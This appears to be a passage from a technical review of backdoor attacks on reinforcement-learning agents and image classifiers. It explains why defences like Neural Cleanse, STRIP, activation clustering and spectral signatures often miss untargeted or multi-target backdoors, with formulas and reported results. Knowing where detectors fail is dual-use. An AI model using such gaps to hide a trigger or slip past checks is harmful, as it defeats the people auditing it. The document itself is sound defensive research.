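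Some results were much weaker than the averages. The driving agent trained with the IQL algorithm lost only 9.1% with 20 triggered steps in a row. One Hopper agent lost just 0.4%, but it had hardly learned to hop.

Agents that play badly without the trigger can also inflate the average percentage loss, because even a small drop is a large share of a low score. In Carla-Lane, five of the nine agents returned less than 50 without the trigger, while the best clean agent scored 440. The other four lost about 34% on average, compared with 47.4% for all nine. Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the algorithms is immune, which is fair as an average over the four tasks, where each algorithm lost between 44% and 65%, but it does not mean that every agent was badly affected.

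Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor. Gong and colleagues used the original steps that the false ones had replaced, and trained for a tenth as long as before. With the trigger shown every 20 steps, performance was then higher than before the extra training by 3.4% in Hopper, 8.1% in Half-Cheetah and 1.2% in Carla-Lane, and lower by 0.9% in Walker2D. Adding random noise to the observations also had little effect on the backdoor, changing the average loss from 31.0% to 30.4%.

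Gong and colleagues tried four existing defences, with mostly poor results. Two of them, activation clustering and spectral signatures, use a network's internal signals to look for poisoned samples. They were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they found poisoned samples without flagging clean ones, and the average score across both methods was between 0.07 and 0.21 on the robots and 0.34 on Carla-Lane. However, clustering scored above 0.9 for three of the nine driving agents, perhaps because the trigger there was a white patch that stood out.

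Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that would set off a backdoor, identified only 2 of the 36 poisoned agents. The fourth defence filters the agent's observations. For the eight Hopper agents that Gong and colleagues list, it restored about 16% of the return lost to the trigger. It did much better on one Half-Cheetah agent, whose return rose from 3,090 to 4,021, close to its normal 4,100.

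Gong and colleagues also recommend that dataset owners publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, so that users can confirm their copy matches the original. This would expose later tampering, but not an owner who poisoned the data before publishing it.

### Why most later attacks are targeted

Most attacks since TrojDRL have used a target action. Rathbun and colleagues (2025) call this the current standard, because it gives the attacker direct control and makes the agent's actions predictable regardless of the state or the consequences. For example, an attacker may want a car to turn sharply at a particular junction, which random steering would not reliably achieve.

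In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues add that action-level backdoors are more flexible than policy-level ones. The attacker can show the trigger at a critical moment, stop once it has had its effect, and show it again to reach a new goal. With a policy-level backdoor, a new goal requires retraining the agent. They also criticise some policy-level attacks for needing control over the training process, but BAFFLE needs only the dataset.

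Targeted attacks are also easier to measure, because an attack success rate of 90% means the same thing in every game, while a score of 50 is good in some games and terrible in others. Having a target action also makes it possible to prove guarantees, as Rathbun and colleagues did for SleeperNets.

Some researchers still work on untargeted backdoors. *UBA-ORL* (2026), an attack on offline agents, builds on BAFFLE and judges malicious behaviour by the return. Yu and colleagues tested their defence, *BehaviorGuard*, against TrojDRL's untargeted version as well as its two targeted ones. *PolicyGuard*, another 2026 defence, was tested only against the targeted version of TrojDRL, "to ensure high attack efficacy", so its results for TrojDRL give no evidence about the untargeted version.

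## Why defences that look for one target action miss untargeted backdoors

Most defences against backdoors come from research on image classifiers, where nearly every attack has a single target label. Some of them let a user check a trained network without having the training data or knowing the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues tried one of these, Neural Cleanse, on their Breakout agents. It recovered the trigger from an agent with a targeted backdoor but not from one with an untargeted backdoor.

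### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a form of trigger inversion, a defence that uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor. The defender needs the trained network, some correctly labelled clean pictures, and computing time.

The method picks one label, $y_t$, and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network give this label to clean pictures of everything else. A pattern has two parts. The colours $\Delta$ are what the pattern paints, and the mask $m$ sets how strongly it covers each pixel, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully replaced). A clean picture $x$ with the pattern added is

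$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

and the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean pictures. Here $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is its error when $y_t$ counts as the right answer, so the first term rewards patterns that produce the label. The second term penalises large patterns, because $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, which for an all-or-nothing mask is just the number of pixels covered. The method adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the pictures to the chosen label.

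The defender repeats the search for every label, then checks whether one pattern is much smaller than the rest. The outlier score of a pattern is its distance from the median size, divided by a measure of how much the sizes normally vary:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{|\,\text{size}_i - \text{median}\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{median deviation}}$$

The median deviation is the median of the distances from the median size. Unlike a standard deviation, it hardly changes if one or two sizes are extreme. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its pattern is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

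The code released with *Neural Cleanse* includes a backdoored network that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. The median pattern size is 64.47 and the scaled deviation is 13.24. The pattern for label 33 has a size of only 16.12, so its score is

$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = 3.65$$

The method flags only label 33. In the paper's own traffic-sign experiments, the trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels (16 in all), so a pattern of this size is about what a defender would hope to find.

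Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and clean versions of each. All the backdoored networks scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2. The method rarely flagged clean labels, except in a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, where it flagged 23 along with the infected one.

### What the method assumes

The reasoning behind Neural Cleanse has three premises:

1. The trigger favours one output. It makes the network give the same label whatever else is in the picture.
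2. A small pattern therefore forces that output. The trigger itself is such a pattern, so the smallest one cannot be larger than the trigger.
3. That pattern stands out, because forcing any other output takes a much larger change.

Some targeted backdoors also break these premises. If the trigger is large, the smallest pattern can be large too. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the square on the traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the infected label no longer stood out. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks, so guessing would be right half the time. Neural Cleanse was right 88% of the time when the trigger was a small patch that worked on any picture. Its accuracy fell to 53% when the patch worked on only one class of picture, and to between 45% and 65% when the trigger was a photo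 filter or a slight warping of the whole image. A backdoor that Neural Cleanse misses is therefore not necessarily untargeted.

A network can also contain many targeted backdoors, each with its own trigger and label. Every infected label then has a small pattern, so small patterns no longer stand out. Wang, Yao and colleagues assumed that most labels would be clean, and they tested how many infected labels their method could handle. Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels were infected. In three other tasks, the limit was between 29% and 37% of the labels. Beyond the limit in the traffic-sign task, comparing pattern sizes failed, but the search still recovered the correct triggers, and a cautious defender could have found them by looking at the patterns.

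An untargeted backdoor breaks the premise that the trigger favours one output, and the other two premises depend on it. The Breakout agent, for example, plays at random when triggered, so each of its four actions has a probability near 25%. Suppose the search is looking for a pattern that forces a move to the left, and it happens to try the exact trigger. The error, usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability of that move, is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$. For a targeted agent that moves left 99% of the time, it would be about 0.01. The search is therefore unlikely to settle on the trigger, which produces a left move on only about 25% of screens, far short of 99%.

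The trigger might still help the search indirectly. If it makes the agent nearly indifferent between actions, a small addition to the trigger could determine which one it picks. But this would be equally true of all four actions, so their patterns would shrink by similar amounts and none would stand out.

The first premise also fails for an agent that plays to lose, like those in the BAFFLE experiments. Its worst action changes from state to state, so the trigger does not force the same action in every clean state the search uses.

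### The test on Breakout

Kiourti and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to one targeted and one untargeted Breakout agent, treating the four actions as labels. For the targeted agent, the method produced a pattern close to the real trigger, the grey square. They judge that a defender who looked at this pattern could claim to have detected the trigger. For the untargeted agent, it produced a different pattern for each of the four actions, none of which identified the trigger.

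Neural Cleanse failed here because none of the four patterns it produced resembled the square trigger. It always produces one pattern for each output, so getting four is not itself a sign of failure. The result also counts against the idea that every pattern would contain the trigger with something added. In their preprint, Kiourti and colleagues call the failure "the expected result", because Neural Cleanse was not designed for a single trigger that leads to several outputs.

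The researchers also measured how often an untargeted agent took each of the nine actions in Crazy Climber. With the trigger present, no single action dominated, and the spread of actions was hard to tell from the agent's behaviour on clean screens without already knowing what normal behaviour looked like. A defender who counted actions to see whether one had suddenly become dominant would therefore have found nothing, though a defender who could compare the counts with those of an agent trained without a backdoor might do better.

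This is very little evidence for the general claim that untargeted attacks can get past existing defences. Kiourti and colleagues tested only one trigger-inversion method, Neural Cleanse, and show its results for a single game. They do not report outlier scores or say how many agents they examined, so the comparison relies on pictures of the recovered patterns. They also tried clustering the training data, which fails for different reasons. The Crazy Climber result describes an agent's behaviour and does not test any defence.

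The BAFFLE experiments add some support, because Neural Cleanse missed nearly all of their poisoned agents. But most of those agents controlled continuous movements, so they had no natural list of outputs for the method to work through. Kiourti and colleagues had predicted in their preprint that such agents would need entirely new defences, since all those known at the time relied on a fixed list. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure in the BAFFLE experiments came from the lack of a target action and how much came from continuous control.

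The argument that Neural Cleanse misses untargeted backdoors is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. Neural Cleanse searches only for patterns that force one action, and an untargeted backdoor's trigger, by definition, does not.

### Few actions, and favourite actions

Neural Cleanse would have trouble with agents even if every backdoor were targeted, partly because many agents have only a few actions. Its outlier score needs enough normal patterns to establish what size is normal. A traffic-sign network provides 42 of them, while a targeted Breakout agent provides three.

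Some invented pattern sizes show how unstable the score becomes with four actions:

| Pattern sizes for four actions | Median | Scaled deviation | Score of the smallest | Flagged? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 9, 60, 65, 70 | 62.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | Yes |
| 9, 40, 65, 100 | 52.5 | 41.5 | 1.0 | No |
| 40, 60, 62, 64 | 61.0 | 3.0 | 7.1 | Yes |

In the first two rows, one action has a pattern of 9 pixels, as it might with TrojDRL's trigger. The method flags this pattern when the other three sizes are close together but misses it when they are spread out. In the last row, the smallest pattern covers 40 pixels and probably isn't a trigger, but it scores almost as high as the real trigger in the first row because the other three sizes happen to be nearly equal.

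With two actions, the score can never flag anything. The median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the median deviation. Both scores are therefore $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$, whatever the sizes are. A defender could still look at the patterns, as Kiourti and colleagues did for the targeted Breakout agent, but would be relying on judgement instead of a threshold.

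A clean policy may also strongly favour one action. A driving agent on an open road keeps going straight in most states, and a very small change makes it go straight in the rest. The smallest pattern that produces this action is therefore tiny, even though nobody has tampered with the agent. With a classifier, the defender can reduce this problem by testing each label only on pictures of something else, but an agent's states do not come labelled with correct actions. The defender could leave out the states where the policy already chooses the action, but those that remain may be close calls where a slight change is enough to switch the policy to it.

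Image classifiers have a version of this problem too. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) describe "intrinsic backdoors", small patterns that happen to make a network with no planted backdoor misclassify images of one class as another. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 40% of clean networks, although they had set it to a target of 5%.

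A small pattern that forces an action is also weaker evidence of harm in an agent than in a classifier, because a single wrong action may not reduce the agent's return. To find out whether a pattern is harmful, a defender has to keep running the agent with the pattern present and measure the return.

### Why STRIP has the same weakness

Some defences check each input while the network is in use. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed blending every incoming picture with other pictures and treating unusually stable answers from the network as a warning sign. A clean picture of an 8 should get varying answers when mixed with a 5, a 3 or a 0. But if the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, and the trigger is still visible after blending, the network keeps answering 7.

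STRIP measures stability by entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to label $i$ for the $n$th of $N$ blended pictures, the entropy of the input is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

The entropy is 0 when the network assigns all its probability to a single answer for each blend. The defender measures the entropy of clean pictures and sets the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, Gao and colleagues missed 1.85% of triggered pictures in one of their five main tests and none in the other four.

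STRIP assumes that a trigger favours one output but, unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't need most outputs to be clean. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting ten triggers into one network, each with a different target label, so that every label was infected. STRIP still caught nearly all the triggered pictures, missing at most 0.1% for any label, because each trigger on its own still produced a stable answer.

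STRIP flags inputs that produce low entropy in the agent's choice of action, so it would probably miss an agent that plays at random when triggered. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four actions, so the triggered screens would look less suspicious than most clean ones. Flagging high entropy instead could cause false alarms. A clean Breakout agent has no reason to prefer any action while the ball is bouncing behind the wall, so its choices there may also be nearly random.

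An agent that plays to lose might be very certain of its action on every blended screen, so the formula above would give a low entropy even if the action changed between blends. But blending also disturbs the positions of the ball and paddle, which the agent needs to find the worst action, so it could equally become less certain. Gao and colleagues excluded a related type of trigger from their threat model, one that works only on certain classes of picture. For these triggers, they found that the entropies of triggered and clean pictures did differ, but that a defender would need examples of triggered pictures to use the difference.

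Kiourti and colleagues did not test STRIP, so its failure on untargeted agents is a prediction. STRIP might also raise false alarms on clean agents, because a policy that favours one action produces stable outputs without any trigger.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Two 2025 studies tested these defences on classifiers whose backdoors had several possible outputs. In one study, the trigger had a random effect, as in TrojDRL's untargeted attack. In the other, the wrong output depended on the input, as in BAFFLE.

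In *CUBA*, Wu and Zhang (2025) studied networks that assign many different wrong labels to triggered pictures. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the entropy STRIP measured for triggered pictures overlapped with that of clean ones or was higher. This result matches the prediction for random play, and Wu and Zhang attribute it to the lack of a single target.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors in Wu and Zhang's tests. Its highest outlier score stayed below the threshold of 2 on all three image datasets. Wu and Zhang attribute this to the triggers, which were faint changes spread over the whole image. The *BEAGLE* tests showed that Neural Cleanse also struggles with image-wide triggers that have a single target, so it is unclear how much the random labels contributed to the failure.

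Wu and Zhang also found that an attack meant to be untargeted can behave like a targeted one. They examined an earlier attack that aimed to make a network mislabel triggered pictures without specifying the wrong label. Of 1,000 triggered pictures from one class, 890 got the same wrong label, because that was the easiest error for the network to learn. A defence that looks for one target might well have caught this attack. The same could happen to an agent, so the Crazy Climber action counts are useful partly because they show that the trigger in that game did not simply make the agent favour one new action.

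Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the premises more cleanly in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. They kept the same small trigger throughout and varied only the number of target labels, so the trigger's size and shape cannot explain any difference between the results. In the networks with several targets, the target label depended on the picture's true class.

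With one target, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for that label was much smaller than those for the other labels, and the defence removed the backdoor. With several targets, all the patterns were of similar size, so the method classified the network as clean. In further experiments with two targets, however, Neural Cleanse succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and the share of triggered pictures that still got the attacker's label had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points or more.

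Wang, Tian and colleagues tested five other defences. All six cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to about 12% or less when the backdoor had a single target, but the rate stayed above 70% in half of the tests with several targets. One of the six, loosely similar to STRIP, looks for answers that remain stable when the defender amplifies some of the network's internal settings. Triggered pictures gave stable answers only when the backdoor had a single target.

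The same defence worked much better on networks in which each target label had its own trigger, which fits Gao and colleagues' experiment with ten triggers. A stability check fails when one trigger can lead to different labels, not simply because there are many target labels.

These results are better controlled than any available for agents, but they are limited as evidence about agents. The backdoors in the All-to-X study gave each class a fixed wrong label, whereas an agent that plays at random has no fixed response. None of the networks made a sequence of decisions, as agents do. The studies support the explanation of why the defences fail, but they did not measure how often those defences would fail on agents.

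### Detectors for several targets

Researchers have also designed detectors that do not assume a single target. An early one, described in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), searches every ordered pair of classes for the smallest change that makes the classifier label most pictures of the first class as the second. This can reveal a trigger that works only on certain classes, but it takes more computing. Ten classes require 90 searches instead of 10, and 43 classes require 1,806.

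Checking pairs also finds more of the innocent patterns that exist in clean networks. The *UMD* method deals with this by asking whether a pattern found for one pair works on another. Suppose the backdoor turns cats into trucks and ships into birds. The same trigger does both, so a pattern recovered from the cats should also turn ships into birds. An innocent pattern that makes cats look like trucks has no reason to do this. For a pattern recovered from pair $i$, Xiang and colleagues define its transferability to pair $j$ as

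$$T_{ij} = \text{share of pictures from source class } s_j \text{ that get label } t_j \text{ when the pattern is added}$$

The method groups pairs whose patterns transfer well to one another, then checks whether the patterns in the group are unusually small compared with the rest. Its threshold rises with the number of comparisons, because one pattern is more likely to be small by chance when there are more of them.

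Xiang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of pictures, including Imagenette, which has larger photographs in ten classes:

| Pictures | Method | Detected, one target | Detected, several targets | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 55% | 20–30% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | UMD | 90% | 85–95% | 10% |
| Traffic signs | Neural Cleanse | 85% | 25–35% | 10% |
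| Traffic signs | UMD | 95% | 80–100% | 10% |
| Imagenette | Neural Cleanse | 85% | 5–30% | 10% |
| Imagenette | UMD | 90% | 75–100% | 20% |

Neural Cleanse did much worse with several targets than with one on all three, while UMD did about as well with either. Comparing patterns across pairs was essential to UMD, because when Xiang and colleagues used only pattern sizes, the detector flagged every clean CIFAR-10 network they tested. Even the full method raised more false alarms than the 5% they aimed for.

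UMD is a good defence against backdoors with several fixed targets, but it does not extend easily to untargeted backdoors in agents. It assumes that each source class has one target. If the response to the trigger is random, the backdoor does not create a reliable pattern for any pair of source and target classes, so there is nothing to transfer. It is also unclear what would replace the source classes in an agent. A defender could group states by the action the policy would normally take, but this does not determine which action is worst. In Breakout, when moving left would save the ball, the other three actions may be equally bad, and an agent that plays to lose could take any of them.

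Any method that looks for outliers also needs normal outputs for comparison, and none remain if every output is a target. *MM-BD* (2022), which presents another detector for classifiers, calls unsupervised anomaly detection "clearly an ill-posed problem" in this situation. The same situation could easily arise in an agent with only four actions.

A defender may be able to remove such a backdoor without detecting it first. The repair method in *MM-BD* does not depend on the number of targets. On ten networks in which every class was a target, it cut the attack success rate to 1.7% and left an average accuracy of 89.3% on clean pictures. Wang, Yao and colleagues also repaired a traffic-sign network in which all 43 labels were infected, each with its own trigger. They retrained it to correctly label pictures carrying the recovered trigger patterns, and the average attack success rate fell to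 2.83%.

That kind of retraining needs a recovered trigger and a correct label for each image. Neural Cleanse did not recover the trigger from the untargeted Breakout agent, and a game does not provide a correct action for each frame. It does provide a score, so a defender can search for patterns that lower the agent's return, whichever actions they cause.

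## Why searching the training data for poisoned samples fails

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned samples instead of the trigger. Two defences from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, do this for classifiers. Both run the training samples through the trained network and examine the activations (the numbers its neurons output) in a layer near the end, where a poisoned sample should look different from a clean one with the same label. Kiourti and colleagues considered both defences for TrojDRL but reported testing only activation clustering, on an agent with a targeted backdoor.

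### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. The network labels an ordinary speed-limit sign correctly because it detects the features of speed-limit signs. It also labels a stop sign with the trigger sticker as a speed-limit sign, but because it detects the sticker and the features of a stop sign.

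The method sorts the training samples by label and reduces each sample's activations to about ten numbers. It then applies k-means, which divides points into $k$ groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. Chen and colleagues set $k = 2$ so that one group would contain the clean samples and the other the poisoned ones.

With 10% of the handwritten digits poisoned, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of samples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw images. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews.

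However, k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender has to decide whether either group is suspicious. Their relative size is one clue. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the groups contained 85% and 15% of the samples, while clean classes usually split more evenly. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) flags the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of the class. This rule can still raise false alarms, because two of Chen and colleagues' clean classes split 70 to 30.

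Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups are separated. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one group, then classify that group with the new network. The new network mostly gave a clean group the label it already had, and a poisoned group the label of the class its pictures really came from.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers instead of groups. For each label, they subtract the average activations $\bar{R}$ from each sample's activations $R(x_i)$ and find the direction $v$ along which the samples vary most. Each sample's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

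$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

If the poisoned samples lie far enough from the clean ones, they determine this direction and get the highest scores. The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring samples from each label, and retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. In one test, they added 500 poisoned pictures to the "bird" class. The defence cut the share of triggered pictures that the network labelled as birds from 89.8% to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. The method missed 7 of the 500 poisoned pictures. When there were 250, it missed 57, although the retrained network labelled just 2.0% of triggered pictures as birds.

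Their theory also suggests that rare poison is harder to find. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average activations of clean and poisoned samples, $\varepsilon$ the share of samples that are poisoned, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on how much either kind varies in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the outlier scores separate the two kinds almost completely if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

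The theorem's guarantee holds only if the poisoned samples lie far enough from the clean ones, and the required distance grows as poisoned samples become rarer. The method may still work when they lie closer than that.

### Clustering the Breakout agent's data

Both defences need the training data, including the poisoned samples. Kiourti and colleagues point out that they therefore can't be used against a strong attacker, who carries out the training and doesn't have to hand over the data. They would also fail against InfrectroRL, which edits the weights after training and leaves no poisoned samples. With a weak attacker, the user does see the data but has to save it while the agent plays.

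Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering on a Breakout agent they had backdoored with a targeted attack, grouping the samples by action instead of label. The poisoned samples did not form a separate cluster, which the researchers attribute to the samples' rarity, since they made up only 0.025% of the training data.

Kiourti and colleagues also clustered a set of samples in which 10% were poisoned. The 10% probably describes the screens chosen for clustering and not the agent's training data, since poisoning 1.25% of the training data was already too much for an agent to learn the game. When k-means split the samples into two groups, it put the poisoned ones in with some of the clean ones. With three groups, the poisoned samples had their own, but the researchers could tell only because they already knew which samples were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would not know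 to choose three groups.

The agent appears to take the target action for two different reasons even on clean screens. Activation clustering assumes that clean samples produce each output for only one reason, so it treats any second group of activations as poisoned.

A simple calculation shows how rarity and multiple reasons both work against the method. Dividing points into two groups reduces their average squared distance from the centre by $p(1-p)\delta^2$, where $p$ is the share of points in one group and $\delta$ the distance between the two centres. K-means looks for the division with the largest reduction. Suppose the clean samples form two equal groups a distance $D$ apart. Separating those groups gives a reduction of about $D^2/4$. Separating the poisoned samples, at a distance $\Delta$ from the centre of the clean ones, gives $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. K-means therefore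 isolates the poison only if

$$\Delta > \frac{D}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

If the Breakout agent took its four actions equally often, each action would have 20 million of the 80 million samples. The strong attacker forces the target action on 10,000 poisoned steps, which is 0.05% of that action's samples. The table compares this share with 10%:

| Poisoned share of an action's samples | Distance at which k-means isolates the poison | Distance at which Tran and colleagues' guarantee applies |
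|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.7 $D$ | 8 $\sigma$ |
| 0.05% | 22 $D$ | 110 $\sigma$ |

When 10% of the training samples are poisoned, they have to be somewhat further from the clean samples than the two clean groups are from each other to be detected. In the Breakout test, they evidently were not far enough away. When only 0.05% are poisoned, the required distance is 22 times the distance between the two clean groups.

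Clustering can still find poisoned samples when a class mixes different kinds of input. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the method found nearly all the poisoned samples. They suggest that the network had never needed to tell those three digits apart, so its activations for them stayed similar. This may not hold for an actor-critic agent. If the actor and critic share most of their layers, those layers must distinguish screens with high expected reward from screens with low expected reward, even when the best action is the same.

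*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a later method for classifiers that replaces k-means with a statistical model and chooses the number of groups automatically. A defender using it on an agent would still have to work out which group was poisoned.

Despite the Breakout result, a trigger can leave a trace in an agent's activations. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) found that triggers produce distinct activations when a defender has clean samples for comparison. Activation clustering and spectral signatures do not use such samples.

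### Retraining without labels

Both defences also require the defender to repair the network after finding the poisoned samples. Chen and colleagues did this by giving the poisoned digits their correct labels and continuing training, which took 14 passes through those samples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to retrain from scratch. The network's error on clean and poisoned digits together fell from about a third to at most 1.6% for every digit.

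An agent has no list of correct actions to use as labels. Kiourti and colleagues argue that this rules out spectral signatures, though they report no experiment. The defender cannot retrain the agent as a classifier, because the only labels available are the infected policy's own action probabilities. Retraining by reinforcement learning means playing the game again, where the agent may meet new poisoned states. Chen and colleagues' most reliable check for a poisoned group also involves retraining, so it has the same problem.

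This objection is strong when the only available simulator is compromised. A user with a trustworthy simulator could retrain in it and would not need to clean the old data.

The objection does not apply to offline agents, because their dataset already contains the rewards. *UBA-ORL* describes retraining from scratch on the remaining data as the standard way to remove the influence of deleted records. The paper deletes whole recorded runs, because removing single steps would break the sequence that the agent learns from. A defender who had found the poison could also delete the affected runs and retrain, but would lose the clean steps in those runs.

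### Later tests on agents

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) tested both defences on a simulated self-driving car. The car had learned to prevent traffic jams on a circular track it shared with 21 human-driven vehicles. A targeted backdoor made it brake or accelerate at the wrong moment when the speeds and distances of nearby cars matched the trigger.

The researchers analysed 80,000 clean samples and 800 triggered ones, a poisoned share of about 1%, which is 40 times TrojDRL's poisoning rate. To use spectral signatures, they had to divide the samples into two classes, acceleration and braking. The triggered samples' scores fell within the range of the clean samples' scores. Activation clustering also failed to separate the triggered samples from the clean ones.

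The silhouette scores in this test were 0.74 for clean data and 0.75 for poisoned data, so they did not reveal the backdoor. Chen and colleagues had suggested treating any score above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 as suspicious. By that standard, the car's clean data would also have looked poisoned. Ordinary driving evidently produced two well-separated groups of activations by itself, which supports Kiourti and colleagues' point that an agent can have several normal reasons for an action.

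Wang, Sarkar and colleagues chose triggers that resembled ordinary traffic, which may have hidden the poisoned samples more than their rarity did. They did not test whether a larger share of poisoned samples would have been easier to find.

*BLAST* (2025) applied both defences to a backdoor in a team of cooperating agents. The outlier scores of poisoned and clean samples had roughly the same distribution, and the paper concludes that its attack withstands existing defences.

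### Targeted and untargeted backdoors

None of these failures shows that untargeted backdoors are harder to find in training data. The defences missed targeted backdoors in both the Breakout and traffic agents. Targeted backdoors in image classifiers can also escape detection. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800 in most tests, even though the defender knew which class to search.

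The search also fails for the same reasons against targeted and untargeted backdoors. An attacker can withhold the training data whatever the trigger does, and an agent has no correct labels for retraining in either case. The rarity of poisoned samples may even be less of an obstacle with TrojDRL's untargeted attack, which needed at least 80,000 poisoned states. If these were spread evenly over Breakout's four actions, each action would have at least 20,000, twice the 10,000 that the strong targeted attack places among the target action's samples.

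An untargeted attack might still be harder to find for another reason, such as its samples being spread over every action. Kiourti and colleagues did not report clustering the data of an untargeted agent. Gong and colleagues tested both defences on untargeted backdoors. The results were mostly poor, but clustering worked well for some of the driving agents. The lack of a target action therefore does not by itself hide poisoned samples from a defender who has the data.

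## Inspecting a trained policy for triggers that lower its return

A trigger that makes an agent play at random favours no action, but it still costs points. A defender can therefore search for whatever lowers the score. If $D$ is the set of triggers the defender is willing to consider, and $\mathcal{E}_\delta$ is the environment with trigger $\delta$ present, the search is

$$\min_{\delta \in D} \; J(\pi, \mathcal{E}_\delta)$$

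This formula doesn't include an action, so it applies equally to agents that play at random, play to lose or always make the same bad move, but Neural Cleanse needs a separate search for each action.

Agents without a backdoor also fail when they observe something strange enough. Huang and colleagues halved the scores of such agents on Atari games by making changes to the input images that were too small to see. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an agent has a backdoor, and a defender has to decide which triggers to consider and how large a drop in return counts as suspicious.

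### Training an opponent to make the agent fail

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to contests between two simulated robots, where the trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves, as in BackdooRL. The defender can run the suspect agent in the game and see its rewards, but has no access to its critic or training data. To look for a trigger, the defender freezes the agent and uses PPO to train an opponent against it. The opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's, so the opponent learns moves that lower the agent's reward.

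The number of possible triggers is enormous. A humanoid robot's move consists of 17 numbers, so a sequence of ten moves has 170 numbers. A four-legged robot's move has only 8, but its sequences are 40 moves long, so each sequence has 320.

The damage also takes time to appear. When Guo and colleagues compared agents playing to lose with normal ones, the difference in total reward was hard to see at first but clear after about 40 steps. They therefore split each search game into two phases. The opponent first makes its 10 or 40 moves, then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the agent's rewards. The opponent receives a large bonus if a humanoid agent falls, or if a four-legged agent's total is an extreme outlier compared with its totals in 500 games against a motionless opponent, and an equally large penalty otherwise. In a test on humanoids, detection improved as the second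 phase grew longer, up to 50 steps.

The pause probably reduces false alarms too. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial blocker in much the same way, and it usually beat a runner without a backdoor. Guo and colleagues found no triggers in agents without backdoors, although their contests included the same kind of game. One likely reason is that their opponent stops moving early, which gives an agent without a backdoor time to recover, while a backdoored agent with memory can keep failing after the trigger has ended.

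The test for each contest covered 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents. The search ran repeatedly on each agent with different random seeds, which change the starting situation, and flagged the agent if any seed produced a trigger. It classified every agent correctly within 2,500 training iterations. In one test, three seeds were enough to catch every backdoor. In the hardest cases, however, only 11.6% of seeds produced a trigger for four-legged robots and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a defender would need almost 40 independent seeds for a 99% chance of finding the trigger. Backdoors in the sumo contest were easier to find than they should have been, because almost any unusual move by the opponent could set them off.

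PolicyCleanse does not assume a target action, and Guo and colleagues tested it on untargeted backdoors. Their standard BackdooRL agents play to lose when triggered, and one variant moves at random. Another variant stands still, which is a targeted response. PolicyCleanse found triggers less often for the two variants than for the standard agents. Guo and colleagues attribute this to weaker backdoors, since the trigger made the variants fail at most 39.4% of the time with four-legged robots and 75.9% with humanoids.

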